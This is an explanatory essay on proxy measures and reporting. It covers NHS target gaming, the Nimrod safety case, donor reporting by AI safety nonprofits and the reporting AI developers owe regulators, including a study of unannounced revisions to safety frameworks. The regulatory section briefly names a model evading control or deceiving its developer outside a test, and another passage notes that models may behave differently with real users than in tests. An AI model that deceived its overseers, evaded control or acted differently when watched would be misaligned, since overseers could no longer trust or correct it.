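Speed matters in an emergency, but it is a proxy for survival. A crew that arrives in seven minutes meets the standard and one that arrives in nine misses it, even if only the second crew saves its patient. The standard was also open to interpretation. Services started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

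Inspectors found the clearest evidence of gaming in the full distribution of ambulance response times. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall unevenly from one minute to the next, with no unusual change around the eighth. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified slower responses. The inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times in this way. The ratings used the percentage of responses within eight minutes, which could not have revealed these changes.

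Bevan and Hood argued that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, a central authority cannot distinguish between four situations.

| What happened | Example from the NHS | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Care is as good as the authority would wish, measured or not | The result that ministers hoped for | Patients' accounts and health outcomes improve as well |
| Measured care is good at the expense of unmeasured care | A hospital saw new eye patients on time by delaying follow-up appointments | Incident records from the neglected service |
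| Staff met the target in a way that defeats its purpose | Emergency patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital until staff could see them within four hours of entry | Timing the patient's whole wait |
| Staff missed the target and hid it in the data | Ambulance services altered response times | The full distribution of times, or an audit of records |

The eye hospital did the most harm in these examples. According to its incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the delays, and that number is probably too low.

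The government did not systematically audit the data, much of which came from the organisations it was rating. Most evidence of gaming therefore emerged by chance or through one-off inquiries. In spot checks at 41 hospital trusts, auditors found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, 7 to 33 percent of organisations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real.

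Some of the reported improvement was very likely real. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3 percent, even though more people were using these departments. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there also rose, from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent, so the official figures evidently overstated how many patients left within four hours.

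The rest of the United Kingdom had a similar health service but no star ratings. In March 2003, according to official figures, hardly anyone on the waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had waited over 12 months. The share who had waited that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

Later research mostly strengthened the case for the targets. Bevan and Richard Hamblin compared ambulance services across Britain in *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (2009) and found that England's published ratings produced better response times than the weaker regimes in Scotland and Wales, even allowing for gaming. Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for the side effects that critics expected from the four-hour target and reported in 2009 that they had found none. Carol Propper and colleagues compared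 England with Scotland in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010) and concluded that waits fell without hospitals neglecting less closely monitored care. These studies use averages, which can hide a disaster at one eye clinic, but they are good evidence that a crude measure with strong penalties can do more good than harm when performance starts out poor.

### The Nimrod safety case

A regulator who distrusts single numbers can ask for a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British industries such as offshore oil have long had to produce safety cases, and researchers have proposed them for advanced AI.

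On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated at the government's request and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The layout of fuel pipes and ducts that made this possible was decades old.

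BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier to find dangers of this sort. Its engineers listed a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft but did not finish assessing it. When BAE handed over its reports, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", and the critical fire hazard was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had nevertheless given its customer the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's project team did not notice, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

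Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He attributed much of the failure to everyone involved believing that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. With the conclusion assumed in advance, the analysis became only paperwork. Two years earlier, the Baker Panel had warned BP that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and can breed complacency.

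This was largely means–ends decoupling. The ministry commissioned and paid for a safety case and obtained an independent signature, but nobody responsible compared the hazard entries with the aircraft until after the crash.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming the conclusion. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to contribute, rather than leaving the work to contractors.

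### What carries over to AI

Deception explains only some of these cases. Some ambulance services altered their records, and BAE misled its customer about unfinished work. But the injury rates at BP and Transocean did not have to be falsified to give false reassurance, because they mainly reflected frequent, minor accidents, and the catastrophes had other causes.

An AI developer could easily repeat Transocean's averaging. Suppose a developer's chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month, and 200 of them lead to harm. The developer then launches a product that works unsupervised on customers' computers, and 50 of its 50,000 sessions lead to harm. The new product's rate of harm is 1,000 per million, 500 times the chatbot's, but the developer's combined rate rises only from 2 to 2.5 per million. Readers would need separate figures for each product to notice the new product's higher rate.

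At Texas City, on the Deepwater Horizon and in the Nimrod, the gap between the proxy and actual safety came to light only after people died. In the NHS, inspectors found a similar gap from a graph of response times, and surveys revealed one by asking patients how long they had waited. The graph showed the detail behind the headline figure, and the surveys drew on a source that the organisation didn't control. Readers of AI safety reports could ask for both kinds of evidence with little effort.

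The comparison with AI organisations fails on the question of what to measure instead, because decades of accidents had taught these industries which precautions work. Chemical engineers knew long before 2005 what happens when a tower of flammable liquid overflows, and US regulations had required refineries to manage such hazards since 1992. Aircraft designers knew to keep fuel away from hot metal. Investigators could therefore name the neglected study or the missing alarm that would have given warning. BP had better indicators available but paid too little attention to them.

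AI developers often have no such list. Researchers disagree about how an advanced model might cause a catastrophe, and there is no long record of comparable accidents to settle the question. Developers also replace their models within months, so experience with one may not apply to the next. They can count familiar harms, such as fraud or leaked personal data, much as a hospital counts incidents, but for the gravest harms they have to rely on proxies that nobody has yet been able to check against outcomes.

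Unlike refinery operators, developers can run a copy of a model through a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. How much they learn depends on whether the model behaves the same way with real users.

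## What do AI safety nonprofits tell their donors?

AI safety nonprofits report to their donors mainly through grant reports and annual reviews. Development charities have done the same for decades, and researchers have studied how this reporting affects the charities' work.

### How reporting to donors affects charities

Ebrahim (2005), in *Accountability myopia*, challenged the common assumption that more accountability improves a charity. He described two kinds of short-sightedness among nonprofits that provide services. They focus on the short term, as he had found earlier, and they treat accountability as a set of separate relationships with individual overseers, although these relationships form a system. A charity with five donors might produce five evaluations, each showing that one grant met its conditions, while nobody asks whether its overall approach works. Ebrahim wanted evaluation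 to help organisations learn, which would require charities to record failures that donors might hold against them.

Stephen Gent and colleagues modelled a related problem in *The Reputation Trap of NGO Accountability* (2015). An NGO needs a reputation for results to raise money, but donors cannot easily see progress towards long-term goals. The NGO may therefore prefer work with quick, visible results to work that would do more for its mission.

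This can happen even to a charity that cares only about doing good. Suppose it can run a quick project that does 3 units of good in each of two years, or a slow one that does 10 units at the end of the second year and has nothing to show before then. With two years of guaranteed funding, the slow project does more good, 10 units to 6. But suppose the donor renews the grant 90 percent of the time after a visible success and only 40 percent after a year without one. On average, the quick project then does 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 units and the slow one does 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the charity does more good by choosing the quick project.

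If a well-known charity's donor would renew 90 percent of the time regardless, the charity would still choose the slow project, which would do 9 units of good on average. The trap therefore mainly affects organisations that are not yet well known, including many AI safety nonprofits. A donor can remove it by committing two years of funding at the start.

However, charity staff don't always do what the reporting form rewards. Agyemang and colleagues (2017), in *Seeking ‘conversations for accountability’*, interviewed and held focus groups with 30 fieldworkers who delivered aid in poor communities in Northern Ghana. The fieldworkers mostly experienced their funders' requirements as outside control. They became skilled at complying but worked around the requirements when local conditions called for something else. Their sense of responsibility to the people they served partly protected their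 work, although earlier research suggested that such control would stifle their initiative. They wanted a say in choosing the measures, and some funders had begun to listen to them during evaluations.

Girei (2023), in *Managerialisation, accountability and everyday resistance in the NGO sector*, used long fieldwork with small local NGOs in East Africa to study how they resist donors' demands in their daily work. This resistance is mostly covert and so hard for outsiders to detect. Girei, who openly criticises the spread of management methods in aid, argued that donors' focus on short-term, measurable performance discourages NGOs from pursuing aims that donors don't share. She concluded that small acts of resistance can change this only as part of a collective political effort.

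The two studies suggest that a donor can receive a fully compliant report from people who think it measures the wrong things. Neither study measured whether donor reporting made aid less effective.

Staff at AI safety nonprofits may be just as committed as the fieldworkers in Ghana, but they get less feedback. A fieldworker can see that a well has run dry and do something about it, even if the funder's form doesn't cover it. Someone who writes a paper on AI regulation may never find out whether it prevented any harm, so a sense of responsibility is less likely to make up for a poor measure.

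### Twenty recommendations

AI governance nonprofits try to influence the laws, standards and company policies that apply to AI. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Lewars (2026) argues that their donors seldom find out whether a grant worked. He describes a grantee that told one of his clients that its project was a success because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee said that only four of them had been even partly implemented.

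The recommendations were a proxy deliverable, but the grantee hadn't been dishonest. Lewars points out that the donor had never asked how many had been implemented. He also accepts that 20 percent may be a good result. One important change in the law could easily justify the whole grant, while four trivial changes might not. The donor would also need to know whether officials would have made the same changes without the grantee. Lewars doesn't name the grantee or its field, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is among AI nonprofits.

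Lewars also cites a finding by Future Matters, a Berlin organisation that researches policy priorities and advises campaigners on strategy. Of 22 major donors who were "earning to give" (working in well-paid jobs in order to donate), 13 couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI developers. Even if the 22 were a random sample of such donors, the group is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. The finding also describes only what donors know, so it would be the same if AI governance work were very effective but hard to observe.

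Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and he recommends that most people giving over $1 million a year hire a monitoring consultant or an advisory firm that, like his, has its own expert. Future Matters raises donations for its own policy work.

Lewars blames donors for much of the problem, because they often model what a grant might achieve but neglect to check the results afterwards. He finds that monitoring is often most rigorous for work that is already well understood, such as handing out mosquito nets, and often absent in policy and advocacy, where results are most uncertain. Even GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour, only began reviewing its past grants in 2025 and has reviewed very few. Some had done much better than its models predicted and some had done worse, so even good forecasts need to be checked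 against results.

### What GovAI reported for 2025

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a London nonprofit that does policy research and trains people for careers in the field. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is public, and GovAI may tell its main funders more in private. The report's main claims fit into the results chain as follows.

| What GovAI reports | Type of evidence | What a donor would still need to know |
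|---|---|---|
| Spending of $11.9 million, almost double the previous year's | Input | What the extra money achieved |
| Research papers, talks and closed meetings | Output | Whether anyone made a different decision because of them |
| 81 fellows on three-month placements and 15 year-long research scholars | Output | What they can do now that they couldn't before |
| Feedback to AI developers on their safety frameworks | Output | What the developers changed |
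| A staff member who served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Access to a decision | Which provisions would otherwise have been weaker |
| 90 percent of survey respondents strongly recommending a part-time course that 16 people completed | Participants' opinion | Whether they used what they had learned |
| About 60 percent of alumni in longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship | Outcome | How many would have had such roles anyway |

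The number of fellows isn't entirely clear, because the director gives a different figure, 74, in the introduction. The discrepancy hardly matters to a donor, who needs to know what the fellowship changed.

The 60 percent figure is the most informative of these because it describes what people did after they left. GovAI also reports that most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. But the 60 percent figure has no comparison group, and GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025, so it could choose people who were already likely to succeed.

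GovAI could estimate the fellowship's effect by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 40 percent of them had a longer-term AI governance role a year later, compared with the 60 percent of fellows who did. The fellowship would then account for the difference of about 20 percentage points. Among 81 fellows, that would be about 16 people who entered the field because of it, rather than the 49 a reader might credit to GovAI. The comparison would be imperfect, since selectors presumably had reasons for preferring the people they chose. But it would take little extra work, because GovAI has already built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and could add the unsuccessful finalists.

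A job in the field is itself only a proxy for influence. A commenter on Lewars's post recalls an organisation that reported a success because someone it had placed in government wrote the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended. The case would have counted as a success whether the organisation measured placements or important memos.

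GovAI's work advising developers on their safety frameworks is harder to assess from outside, though a single changed clause could matter more than a year of papers. GovAI describes the research and feedback involved but no changes that resulted. There may be a good reason for this, since a developer that asks for advice in confidence may not want its adviser to publish the flaws in its first draft.

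GovAI's numerical goals for 2026 include about 100 fellows, 18 to 20 research scholars and a research team 25 to 50 percent larger. Donors can easily check these next year, but they are goals for inputs and outputs. GovAI also plans to deepen its research on biological risk, partly to inform the choice of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It could turn this plan into an outcome goal, such as a developer or government adopting a threshold based on its research by the end of the year.

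### Targets with a probability attached

GovAI can't promise that a government will follow its advice, and a donor who demanded such a promise would probably get a worthless one. Lewars suggests that the grantee and donor agree a few targets in writing before the grant is paid. The grantee would estimate its probability of meeting each target, and once a year they would record which ones it met and which it missed.

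In 2025 his firm agreed on such a plan with a climate advocacy group in the United States. The group estimated that it had a 25 percent chance of protecting a credit subsidy and other funding at the Department of Energy, and a 60 percent chance of preserving tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029. It could instead have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers, which it would almost certainly have achieved.

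The probabilities can help show whether targets are too ambitious or too cautious. Fundraisers may offer a donor impressive milestones, but the staff responsible for them may give much lower odds when asked for a number. A plan in which every target has a 95 percent chance of success may be too cautious, and Lewars would check whether such targets are worth meeting.

Lewars doesn't propose a formula for scoring the forecasts. A common one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950:

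score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the target is met and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the climate group failed to protect the funding but preserved the tax credits. Its forecasts would score as follows:

25 percent, failed: (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625

60 percent, succeeded: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

The average is about 0.11. A group that wrote 50 percent beside every target would always score 0.25.

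The Brier score rewards a forecaster for saying what they believe. If the grantee thinks the true chance is q but states p, its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The grantee can't change the last term by misstating the odds, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. If the climate group believed it had a 25 percent chance but claimed 60 percent to impress the donor, its expected score would rise from 0.1875 to 0.31.

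A donor shouldn't use the score to rank grantees. By the same formula, an honest forecast of 95 percent has an expected score of 0.0475, about a quarter of the expected score for an honest forecast of 25 percent. A nonprofit that only attempts easy things will therefore look better than one that attempts hard things and is equally honest about its chances.

Donors also can't learn much from a few targets about whether a grantee is overconfident. Suppose a grantee has ten independent targets and gives each a 30 percent chance. If those odds are right, it will still meet one or none of them about 15 percent of the time. If the true odds are only 15 percent, it will do so about 54 percent of the time. One success in ten should therefore make a donor suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the grantee was overconfident. Real targets are also seldom independent. Several of the climate group's depended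 on votes in Congress, so a single election could make many of them fail together. Donors need several years of forecasts, or forecasts from many grantees, to judge calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of success.

### When money depends on the forecast

The Brier score encourages honesty only if nothing more valuable depends on the forecast. Suppose a donor adds $1,000 to a grant for every percentage point of stated probability, then deducts $100,000 times the Brier score once the result is known. In general, if the grant rises by g as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1, and the deduction is k times the score, the grantee does best by stating:

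p = q + g/(2k)

Here g and k are both $100,000, so the grantee gains by overstating its chances by 50 percentage points. If it believes it has a 25 percent chance of meeting a target, it will claim 75 percent.

The donor could reduce the exaggeration to 5 points by raising k to $1 million. But an honest forecast of 25 percent would then cost the grantee $187,500 on average, compared with $47,500 for one of 95 percent, so few nonprofits would propose a difficult target.

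Paying for success also encourages nonprofits to choose easy targets. Suppose a donor ignores the stated probabilities and pays $100,000 for each target met. The grantee gains nothing by misstating the odds on a target already in the plan, since the bonus doesn't depend on them. But a target with a 95 percent chance of being met is worth $95,000 to the grantee on average, compared with $25,000 for one with a 25 percent chance. The grantee will fill its next plan with easy targets and argue that every doubtful result was a success. A donor who renews grants only for nonprofits that meet most of their targets creates the same incentive, even without a bonus.

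Lewars tells donors to judge calibration as well as the success rate, and he thinks they can reasonably keep funding difficult work that missed every objective. But he also tells them to use the results in future decisions, and grantees will respond once they notice. A donor can weaken the incentive by committing money for several years and using the results mainly to decide which kinds of work to fund. Removing it entirely would require ignoring the results, which would leave little reason to collect them.

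A probability also doesn't measure what the grant contributed. A bill may have a 65 percent chance of passing because many powerful groups support it. A donor could ask for a second forecast of the chance without the grant. If that were 62 percent, the grant's estimated effect would be 3 percentage points. Nobody can score the second forecast, because only one of the two futures will happen, but the donor would at least know how much the grantee claims the grant would help.

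### The case for asking less

Reporting takes time away from the work that donors want to fund. Lewars estimates that a plan like the climate group's should take a grantee about half a day. A commenter with nonprofit experience replied that it usually takes longer for even one funder, and far longer when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars answered that the grantee could report the results in his example in under ten minutes, but acknowledged that he might be oversimplifying. They are partly discussing different tasks, because agreeing which bills to count takes longer than recording whether they passed.

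Philea's *The accountability paradox* (2025), an opinion article by Chris Proulx, describes a similar burden in financial reporting. A charity that buys medical supplies may have to record the purchase under three different headings for three funders. Proulx argues that this rewards charities for skill at filling in forms, shuts out small organisations and still leaves funders unable to compare charities. He recommends a common accounting standard that his organisation, Humentum, helped to develop. The commenter and Lewars similarly agreed that funders should share targets. Lewars would have the funders negotiate with one another, because a grantee is poorly placed to tell one donor to accept another's form.

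Supporters of trust-based philanthropy, who give with few conditions and leave decisions to the grantee, have a stronger argument. If staff already care about the mission, measuring part of their work may draw them away from the rest, as in the example of the contractor on a fixed wage. The Ghanaian fieldworkers are some evidence that commitment can achieve things that measurement doesn't. Lewars replies that a good organisation should want to know whether its work is effective, and that the failings of the old reports don't justify asking for nothing. His proposal would also give grantees some of the influence over measures that the fieldworkers wanted, provided grantees can refuse a bad measure. But he considers refusing to agree to ambitious, clearly defined targets a "huge red flag", so a grantee with a sound objection may keep quiet.

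Future Matters warns that a group can ruin its most important relationships by publicly claiming responsibility for a political decision, since few lawmakers want to hear that a lobby group wrote their bill. Donors can ask in private instead. Lewars has found that congressional staff will say how influential a group was if someone phones them, and that the best grantees can show that language in a law came from their work. A donor who asks privately learns more than the public does, and other donors have to trust that donor's account or repeat the calls.

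Meeting a policy target doesn't show that the policy is good. People who worry about AI disagree about whether slowing its development would make the world safer, and a donor who thinks it wouldn't will count a successful campaign for a slowdown as a failure. Lewars accepts this as a risk of funding such work. Monitoring can show the donor that a bill passed and perhaps who influenced it, but the donor has to decide beforehand whether the bill is worth passing.

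## What do AI developers report to regulators, and how much can a reader check?

A regulator can demand a report from an AI developer and seek a penalty if the developer doesn't file it. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each set out what developers of the most capable AI models should report about catastrophic risk. All three rely heavily on safety frameworks, which developers write themselves and can rewrite. A reader therefore needs to know what a developer promises in its framework and what changed between versions.

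### Who must report what, and when

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's archived text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

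The EU's AI Act sets safety rules for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show compliance in other ways.

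| Subject | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and review it every year | Give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it; reassess it at least every 12 months | As in California |
| Change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Describe how and why it changed; give the AI Office the new version within five business days | As in California |
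| New model | Publish a transparency report by the release date | Give the AI Office a detailed report, normally by the release date | As in California |
| Risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | Describe this use in the model's report | Send a summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months |
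| Serious incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |

Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. In both states, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer must report harm from such a risk. It must also report a loss of control, or theft of or tampering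 with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), but only if someone is injured or dies. A developer must report an incident that has not yet caused harm only if a model deceived it, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, California law would not require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident, but the EU code would require a report within five days. The state laws can miss dangerous events that have not yet caused harm, just as BP's injury rate left out the vapour releases at Texas City that hurt nobody.

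The EU code also requires more detail than California's reporting form, which covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A developer that follows the EU code must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, update the report every four weeks, and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause and any related pattern of near misses.

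### Documents, procedures and results

A duty to report can require a document, a procedure or a result, and these differ in how easily a reader can check them.

| Duty | What it requires | How a reader could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Document | Read it |
| Explain a change to the framework | Document | Compare the two versions |
| File a statement of owners and contacts (New York) | Document | Check company records |
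| Follow the framework | Procedure | Obtain internal records or talk to staff |
| Assess each model's risks and monitor it after release (EU) | Procedure | Compare the model's report with test records |
| Report what the risk assessments found | Test result | Repeat the tests or examine samples |
| Report serious incidents | Harm or a warning of harm | Look for cases that victims, journalists or staff have reported elsewhere |

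In their transparency reports, smaller developers in California and New York only have to give a website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. However, each developer chooses its own tests, so it could meet this requirement by accurately summarising a test that reveals little about those risks.

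The EU code makes such a test easier to spot. A developer must give the AI Office all test results relevant to a model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the office asks. The developer must compare the risk with and without safeguards. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the model is safe would fail, so the AI Office can check later whether any have occurred.

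Test results do not measure outcomes. Neither state requires developers to report how much their models are used, so even with a complete list of incidents, a regulator could not calculate how often a model causes harm.

Both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation in California is legally unclear. The penalty appears to make voluntary promises binding, but it also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A developer that promises only to consider pausing training when a model reaches a threshold can comply by discussing a pause, even if it then carries on training.

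Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This should discourage lies and some misleading omissions, but not honest reports of results from the wrong test.

The public can check less than regulators can. Incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from both states' public records laws, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how someone defeated a safeguard could help others do it. But it means outsiders depend on the regulator to read the filings closely.

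The experts who led the drafting of the EU code doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

### How much of a revision do developers announce?

The published frameworks are the part of this system that anyone can check. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers would miss if they relied on developers' own accounts of changes to the frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks (43 files), nine related documents, and every announcement, changelog and marked-up copy. Seven developers had released at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced commitments through 12 of their revisions, which produced 710 entries to classify.

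Zhu coded commitments, meaning any statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result.

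Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

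lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

One change by Google DeepMind shows how the coding works. Its February 2025 framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached it if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed the threshold to require that a model "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

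The new passage covers the same threshold, so Zhu matched the two and coded the change as a material weakening. The other edits support that coding better than the removal of "2x", which is the most noticeable change. Under Zhu's own rules, an item after "e.g." is only an illustration, and dropping one isn't normally material. If AI progress has already risen to 1.5 times its 2020–2024 rate, doubling the recent rate means reaching three times the old one. A model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so also no longer meets the definition, so the warning may come only after the acceleration has happened.

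Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of these capability levels, but did not say that this threshold had become looser. Zhu therefore coded the change as partly announced, which counts as a silent change on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes. These accounts did not mention 252 of the 392 material changes on the strict reading, or 118 on the lenient one.

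| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
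| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate. The comparison therefore leaves out any developer that explains nothing, even though its readers are worse off.

Developers did not announce some important changes. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Meta, by contrast, disclosed a major weakening in its changelog, where it said that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

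Developers can also change a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one, Meta narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that matched the most capable ones without exceeding them.

A longer account doesn't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was over 14,000 words long but contained only three separate items, and readers could not have identified two thirds of the changes from it. Developers that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, although eight revisions are too few to establish this. Zhu found no reliable difference between narrative accounts and itemised lists.

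The best way to report a revision is with a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one that Anthropic published for a later, smaller revision and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

### Are developers weakening their frameworks?

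The 12 revisions made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which Zhu's rules class as weakenings. Excluding those 54 from both totals lowers the share to 70 percent. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so in all they added or strengthened 249 and weakened, removed or relocated 230. These counts can't establish whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to pause training may matter more than a dozen promises to hold meetings.

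Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, they made 70 percent of weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though some revisions had only two or four strengthenings. If developers were equally open about both kinds of change, at least seven of eight revisions would still differ in the same direction about 7 percent of the time by chance.

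On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with developers leaving out 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings altogether. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague about it if it was a weakening.

Zhu argues that this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. If the changelog writers had just overlooked changes outside their own area, they would have had no reason to overlook weakenings more often. The lenient result makes this argument less convincing, because it shows little difference in what the writers overlooked. Zhu suggests that the writers may just have been keener to promote their new commitments, and does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

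The study is a preprint by a single author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks, although Anthropic's framework is among those studied. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha between Zhu's codes and those of two further Claude models was 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

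Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. But the lenient rate has been less stable. It was 53 percent until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent in the same review. The strict rate is therefore the more stable figure, but it includes many changes the developer had at least hinted at.

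The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, 49 percent were silent on the strict reading and 20 percent on the lenient one. Without similar figures for other industries, nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

SB 53 may not improve matters. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after. These figures show no sign of progress, but they are too little evidence to judge the law. A developer has to justify a material modification, but it can do so by explaining the revision's general aim without listing what changed. The EU code's requirement to describe "how and why" a framework changed also allows a vague account, so Zhu wants regulators to require a full list of changes.

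### What a framework's score can show

Stelling and colleagues scored the contents of 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

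These percentages measure how close developers come to an ideal that none has met, not how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a developer matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

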